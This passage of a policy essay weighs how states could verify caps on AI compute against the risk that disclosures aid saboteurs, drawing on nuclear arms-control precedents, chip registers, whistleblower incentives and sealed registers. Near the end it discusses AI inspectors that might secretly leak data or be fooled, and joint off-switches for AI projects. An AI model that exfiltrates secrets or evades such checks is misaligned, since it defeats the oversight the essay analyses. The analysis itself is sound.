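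American analysts probably have much less material of this kind about China. China is also harder to spy on, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025. Its leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and the state faces fewer legal limits on watching its own citizens. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Arnold thought security at American AI companies was poor, though he saw some signs of improvement.

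The Chinese side is more open about its models. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish models that foreigners can download and test. But a published model provides no evidence about the models a company keeps private, and a government that feared sabotage could stop companies from publishing.

These differences affect how much a verifier can trust records that agree. To hide a large training run from inspectors, Washington might have to get a private utility, a cloud company and a chip maker to give matching false accounts, and any of them might refuse or leak. Beijing could more easily direct their Chinese counterparts to do so. The two countries would differ less if Washington took over its leading AI projects, since it could then classify the records and vet the staff. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be heavily involved in future AI projects.

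Chips that China makes itself are the hardest for a foreign verifier to count, because no foreign seller has invoices for them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the site runs on Huawei's own chips, that figure is a minimum for the national total of Chinese-made chips, which could be many times larger.

Foreign companies have some data on the chip factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or the number of its lithography machines. ASML has records of the machines it sold to China, and it expects sales there to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Eastland. The estimate would be loose, since the same machines can also make chips for phones.

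American export controls may make China's stock of AI chips harder to count. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and a buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips may turn to Huawei or a smuggler, neither of which will give Washington its sales records. The bills in Congress would also require companies like ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Those companies' engineers are presumably among the few foreigners who see the factories from inside. Washington may well think that slowing China's AI projects is worth the loss of information, but a future verifier would start with a less complete list of chips.

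American companies design most of the chips in American data centers and don't report their sales to the Chinese government. China can read American permits and company filings, but it would need the US government's cooperation to get a reliable count of the chips.

### What whistleblowers can add

An insider can supply the facts that are hardest to get from outside: who is using a data center, what they are training and how far they have got. An insider may also know about a site that isn't on any list.

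Suppose 500 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. By the same formula as for sampling a log, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them reports it. If protection and rewards raised each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 92%. If the government then limited knowledge of the run to 50 people, that chance would fall to 22%. In reality the chances aren't independent, because one harsh punishment could silence everybody.

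Money can encourage people to report. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would apply the same percentages to chip smuggling, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. The bill would keep informants' identities confidential and forbid employers from firing or harassing them. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval.

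This model works less well against a foreign government. The United States can fine a chip distributor and share the money with an informant, but it can't collect a fine from a Chinese military laboratory, so a treaty would need a separate fund for rewards. A ban on dismissal would also do little to protect an engineer whose government runs the secret project and could imprison them. They would need a reporting channel their government couldn't monitor, and probably a safe country where they and their family could live.

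Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support and cooperation between countries to protect informants. They also warn that a government could physically or digitally stop its staff from contacting a verifier. To get around this, they suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If the inspectors saw everyone privately, an employee who had something to report wouldn't have to stand out by asking for a meeting.

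## Can the same disclosure serve both purposes?

The same disclosures can only partly serve both purposes. Inspectors and saboteurs both want to know where a rival's biggest data centers are and what runs in them. But chip serial numbers help only inspectors, while details of power supplies and networks mostly help saboteurs. States could verify some kinds of caps on compute while withholding much of what an attacker would want, though no verification design withholds all of it.

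### Why proof can expose a target

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the inspections that could dispel fears of cheating may also make a state easier to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

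In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. If we leave out the cost of arming and the lower value of future benefits, the first state keeps to a deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer for compliance, and *G* is what the other state would gain by arming successfully. If λ is 10%, the watching state must detect at least a third of attempts when *G* is four times *S*, and at least 78% when *G* is eight times *S*.

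More openness raises τ, but it may also tempt the watching state to attack. A deal therefore needs a minimum level of openness to deter cheating and a maximum level to keep the inspected state safe. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can satisfy both states. If openness revealed nothing of military value, the states in the model would always find a deal. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results when both states can arm.

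Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance must think *G* is very large, so a cap would need a great deal of openness. A cluster that can break the cap in three days also raises λ, which increases the openness needed.

Supporters of MAIM want each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable, so they see exposure differently. If a rival can already find and disable a data center, its owner loses little by putting the address in a treaty. The owner risks more by disclosing facts the rival doesn't know, such as which tenant is training the most advanced model or which substation the building can't run without.

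### Hard to tell apart and used everywhere

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer monitoring to detect a violation. If the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will see a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty. An attacker could use that information to choose wartime targets or find new openings for peacetime sabotage.

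Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. They describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where technologies are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much.

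Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They expect military and civilian AI systems to differ mainly in their code, which states won't want to show each other. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although this means responding only after the damage is done.

Their verdict is about AI systems in general, but a compute cap applies to chips. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and to recognize, and biotechnology, which is hard to see and to recognize. That seems a better description, because an outsider can recognize a big data center but can't tell whether it is training a model or serving customers.

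Nuclear power plants posed the same problem. An American official wrote in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear facilities from outside but usually couldn't tell what went on in them without inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments accepted those inspections partly because nuclear technology is isolated. Inspecting a reactor reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a data center might reveal a good deal more, since one cluster can serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

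The type of cap therefore affects how much a state must expose. Inspectors only have to count chips to check a cap on how many a state has, but to check a cap on operations per run they must examine the runs themselves, where the most sensitive secrets are.

### The register, entry by entry

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have each government submit a register of its chips. Someone verifying a cap on training runs would also want information about power, tenants and workloads. The table covers each of these items, and its last column suggests a version that would reveal less.

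| Entry | What a saboteur could do with it | What a verifier could do with it | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Aim a missile | Send inspectors | The region, with the address disclosed only before a visit |
| Number and type of chips | Rank sites by importance | Add up the stock | None, since the verifier needs this number |
| Serial numbers | Very little | Make sure the owner doesn't count or show the same chip at two sites | None needed |
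| Links between chips | Pick out clusters that can train large models | Pick out clusters that could break the cap | Confirmation that links are below an agreed speed |
| Power and cooling | Find equipment the site can't run without | Check roughly whether the declared work is plausible | Total energy use, without a wiring plan |
| Tenant | Find the feared project | Add up one developer's work at several sites | A code for each tenant |
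| Workload log | Time an attack | Check the size of each run | A verdict on whether each run was within the cap |
| Chip transfers | See where a project is moving | Follow chips between counts | Serial numbers and regions |

Only the serial numbers in the register are close to harmless. Most of the other entries help both verifiers and saboteurs, but a verifier can often use a vaguer version than a saboteur would want. The register can leave out where a developer keeps copies of its model, what air defenses protect a site and how its network is secured, because no inspector needs to know these things.

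Repeated updates can reveal more than any one entry. Daley warns that the pattern of outages could expose how reliable a country's computing is. It could also show a saboteur whether an attack worked, which is usually hard to learn. For example, one of the covert attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues list makes chips fail more often, and if the treaty required the owner to report every broken chip, the saboteur would see the effect in those reports. Reporting failures once a year, as one national total, would give the saboteur much less information.

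### What the nuclear treaties kept hidden

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar choices about nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that they checked compliance with some treaties using only satellites and, presumably, spies. Under others, they also declared the number, type and location of every weapon the treaty limited, and inspectors visited to check. Baker reports that the strongest of these systems had no known major failures.

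The ABM Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable by limiting their missile defenses. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Satellites could see the launchers and their large radars, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty also prohibited deliberate concealment and interference with the other side's satellites. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the treaty as an example of an agreement that served disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. A disclosure agreement on AI might also attract supporters of both deterrence and a compute cap, even if they wanted it for different reasons.

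An understanding not to fortify data centers would follow the ABM Treaty's logic, but the most important protection for a data center may be one that satellites can't detect. They can spot a tunnel under construction but not a better-secured network. States also have good reasons to want secure networks. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to protect their models from terrorists, and many of the same measures would also hinder a rival's saboteurs.

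The ABM Treaty left most cities exposed, but both countries protected their missiles in hardened silos. Under MAIM, states would have to leave the AI projects themselves exposed, which is closer to leaving the missiles unprotected.

**SALT I**, also from 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A similar proposal had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Another reason, according to Vaynman and Volpe, is that Soviet missile sites had become easier to distinguish from space-launch sites. In 1962 American intelligence could identify the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and for missiles. By the late 1960s it was putting its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like launch pads for spacecraft, so negotiators could stop asking for inspections.

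A silo held one missile, but a data center may hold a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. SALT I had a milder version of this problem because it limited launchers, not warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on one missile. A data center's owner can similarly increase its computing power by replacing the chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia could go from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 200,000 with equipment as efficient as Colossus 2's. The building and its power supply could look the same from above.

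The missile silos suggest a way to make inspections less intrusive. States could agree to do large training runs only at designated sites and to keep the links between chips slow everywhere else. Inspectors would still have to check the links, but at most sites they wouldn't need to see the code.

START, signed in 1991, also covered missiles on trucks. Each side had to base these launchers in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometers, where inspectors could count them. But the launchers could leave to move around a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Greece. After a launcher drove away, inspectors still knew how many launchers there were but no longer knew where that one was. START could therefore require detailed declarations without giving an attacker a permanent list of targets.

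Data centers are fixed in place, so an inspector who learns the address of one gives a missile planner information that will stay accurate for years. An operator can move only the work, by transferring a training run or a copy of a model to another building. The nearest equivalent to START would let inspectors count every chip without learning which building was running the most important job. This could work for a cap on the stock of chips, but it would be much harder under a cap on training runs, because the inspectors would have to examine the most important job.

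Baker argues that states could tolerate disclosing the locations of their data centers, since the two superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This is convincing for large data centers, which satellites can find anyway, but less so for small ones, which a rival might otherwise never find. Attacking the bases was also extremely dangerous because they held weapons that could be used to retaliate. A data center has no such weapons, though its government may be able to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

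### A buried site that passes inspection

The two purposes conflict most clearly over hardening. Suppose a state buries 100,000 H100-equivalents inside a mountain, declares them and admits inspectors. Inspectors checking a cap would find these chips no harder to count than the same chips on the surface. The buried chips may even be easier to monitor, because a tunnel has few entrances and inspectors can watch what passes through them, as they once did at the gates of missile plants.

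A hardened site is much less acceptable to a state that relies on sabotage, because that state can no longer count on a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja see hostile intent when a state combines hardening with secrecy, but the intent is much less clear when a state hardens a site and opens it to inspectors.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, hardening could even make a verified cap easier to agree on. States resist inspections because a rival might use the findings in an attack. If a site could survive the attack, its owner would risk less by revealing where it was. Supporters of a cap might therefore welcome hardening, which supporters of MAIM would see as a threat.

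The disagreement matters most if the owner later expels the inspectors. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the buried cluster could finish an illegal run in about three days, probably before anyone decided to attack, so burying it might make little difference. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the run would take 290 days. Other states would have plenty of time to attack a site on the surface, but burial could rule out an attack.

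A compromise might allow burial only for small sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. States could let each other bury clusters of that size, for military or emergency use, and keep larger ones on the surface. They would also have to stop owners from linking several buried sites. The compromise wouldn't work under the lower caps, because the same cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month.

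### Fewer and larger sites

Both purposes are easier to achieve if a state gathers its chips into a few large, monitored data centers. The draft treaty would help by requiring clusters to be moved into declared facilities. Inspectors would have to make about 33 visits a day to see each of 1,000 sites once a month. With ten sites, they would make one visit every three days, and it would be practical to leave permanent monitoring equipment at each.

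A saboteur also gains from having only ten places to watch. More importantly, consolidation removes the small clusters that could keep a project going after an attack. To stop a project rather than just delay it, an attacker has to disable almost all of the rival's chips. That is nearly impossible if the attacker must find thousands of small clusters. It is much more realistic if nearly all the chips are in ten known buildings, although the attack would still have to disable all ten.

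The country that owns the sites has the most to lose from disclosure. An attacker that disabled five of ten equal sites would halve the country's AI compute, including any that its hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on. That could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis. Each side might accept the risk if the other did too, but a country that depended more heavily on AI would be risking more.

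Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places, much as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from big cities. This would protect people living nearby, but an attack would still disrupt service to customers. States could reduce that disruption by putting the chips for large training runs in separate data centers from those that serve the public. An attacker would then have less reason to hit the data centers that serve the public, and inspectors could concentrate on the training sites. But operators could no longer switch chips between training and serving customers as demand changed.

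### Separating the count from the target list

Location checks that give only a rough position might let a verifier count chips without giving a missile planner their exact location, but they would hide only sites that are already hard to find. The best accuracy reported for checks that time a chip's replies is about 20 miles, so the chip could be anywhere in a circle of more than 3,000 square kilometers. A 100-megawatt data center would stand out in satellite pictures of that area, while a one-megawatt site would be hard to tell apart from hospitals and hotels.

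A sealed register would give similar protection without special chips. The owner would publish the number of chips at each site but replace the address with a hash, the same kind of short code that Cankaya and colleagues would use to record network traffic. When inspectors picked an entry, the owner would have to reveal an address that matched the code. The owner would also have to mix a secret random number into each hash, because analysts could otherwise hash the address of every suspicious building and look for a match.

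Suppose a register has 1,000 entries, 5% of them false, and inspectors open 50 at random each quarter. In the first round, they have about a 92% chance of picking at least one false entry, while 95% of the addresses stay secret. But after two years, they will have seen about a third of the addresses.

The same system could help with undeclared sites. If a satellite or an informant pointed to a suspicious building, the owner would have to open the matching entry or admit that there wasn't one. But sealing the addresses wouldn't hide the largest sites, since analysts could easily guess which building held half a million chips. A state could therefore still plan an attack to delay a rival's project, but it wouldn't have the locations of the small sites it would need to stop the project.

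Daley proposes a more general standard, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The state under inspection should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited what inspectors could learn. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realized that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was to give inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

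A filter for AI could report only whether a training run had exceeded the cap. But even yes-or-no answers could reveal too much if inspectors chose the questions. They could ask whether a run had used more than half of some maximum, then whether it had used more than a quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the run's size to a range 1/1,024 as wide as the original. The treaty would have to fix the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

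Analysts could also combine the answers with satellite pictures, power data and job advertisements, or store them until better AI could extract more. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that filters would work against a state. He also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying provides less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state then fears spying even more.

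States could instead give the full data to a neutral organization that reported only violations. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would, in principle, remove the trade-off. Both sides would still have to trust the organization to report what it finds and to keep spies out. The United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so a careful government would probably want technical protection as well.

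Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as an inspector. It would examine code and commands inside the data center and report only whether the operator was creating a new destabilizing model. A human inspector might remember or leak other secrets, but the owner could erase the AI system after the visit.

They call the idea speculative. The system would have access to the owner's most valuable secrets, so the owner would want to be sure that it had no hidden way to send them out. The other side would want to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system and that deceptive code couldn't fool it. Both sides would also have to agree on what "destabilizing" means. A compute cap would be easier to check, since the system would only have to add up operations, but the system couldn't inspect an undeclared site.

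If those problems could be solved, a verdict on what a site was doing might be the most useful disclosure for both purposes. It would help inspectors check compliance with a compute cap and help a rival avoid the deadly mistake of attacking a harmless building. A saboteur could also use an unfavorable verdict, or a refusal to allow the check, to decide where to look. The owner of a harmless site would therefore have more reason to cooperate than the owner of a secret project.

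### From a target list to a verified count

A state that already has the information for sabotage would still have to add a great deal to verify a cap:

- the number of chips at every site, including sites too small to be worth attacking;
- factory, sales and import records, to check whether the declared chips are all the chips;
- evidence of what the chips did over time, if the cap applies to training runs;
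- a way to add up one developer's work across several sites;
- findings it can show to other treaty members without exposing its spies.

The state would need the rival's consent for most of this, since the rival's own companies and officials hold so many of the records.

But its old intelligence would remain useful. National spy agencies already give tips to international nuclear inspectors, as Baker notes, and they could do the same for data centers. The state could also check a rival's register against its own secret list of sites to test whether the rival had reported honestly.

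Suppose a rival declares 200 sites in a register. The watching state had already found 40 sites, and 38 of them are in the register. The two missing sites show that the register is incomplete. If the 40 were a fair sample, the register would cover about 95% of the rival's sites, and about ten would be missing. The real number is probably higher, because sites that a government hides from inspectors are also harder for spies to find. The test works only if the rival doesn't know which sites the watching state has found, so the watching state would have to keep its list secret until the rival had submitted the register.

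Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that deterrence makes states more willing to accept verification, because they won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason and the risk of sabotage provides one. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a credible threat may itself require inspections, but that is a separate problem. West Germany's experience offers some support for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. In 1967, its officials worried that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that inspections would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

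Iraq is the strongest evidence against the claim. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and it also wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service because the inspections could help his enemies reach him. The CIA reportedly used some inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. The United States invaded in 2003.

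Deterrence could produce the same misunderstanding. If a state has threatened to sabotage its rival's data centers and then asks for detailed access to them, the rival might refuse because it fears sabotage, and the refusal could look like proof of a secret project. If the rival had also hardened its sites, Hendrycks and Khoja's advice would make this mistake more likely. A government that runs an AI project has less to fear from inspectors than Saddam did, since they wouldn't be entering its leader's private quarters, but it might still think its survival depended on the project.

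Starting with less sensitive information would reduce the danger. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. States could begin by sharing total chip numbers, serial numbers and the addresses of sites already visible to satellites. This would add little to a target list. They could then try sharing verdicts on what the sites were doing, and share workload logs only after testing ways to filter them.

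Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, which would let states disable an AI project together without missiles or hackers. In principle, a verifier could then respond to a violation without knowing how to attack the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that such tools require approval from several parties. If the state that owns the chips were one of them, it could block a shutdown after cheating. If it weren't, its rivals could switch off chips its economy depended on, so accepting the switch would take at least as much trust as accepting their inspectors.
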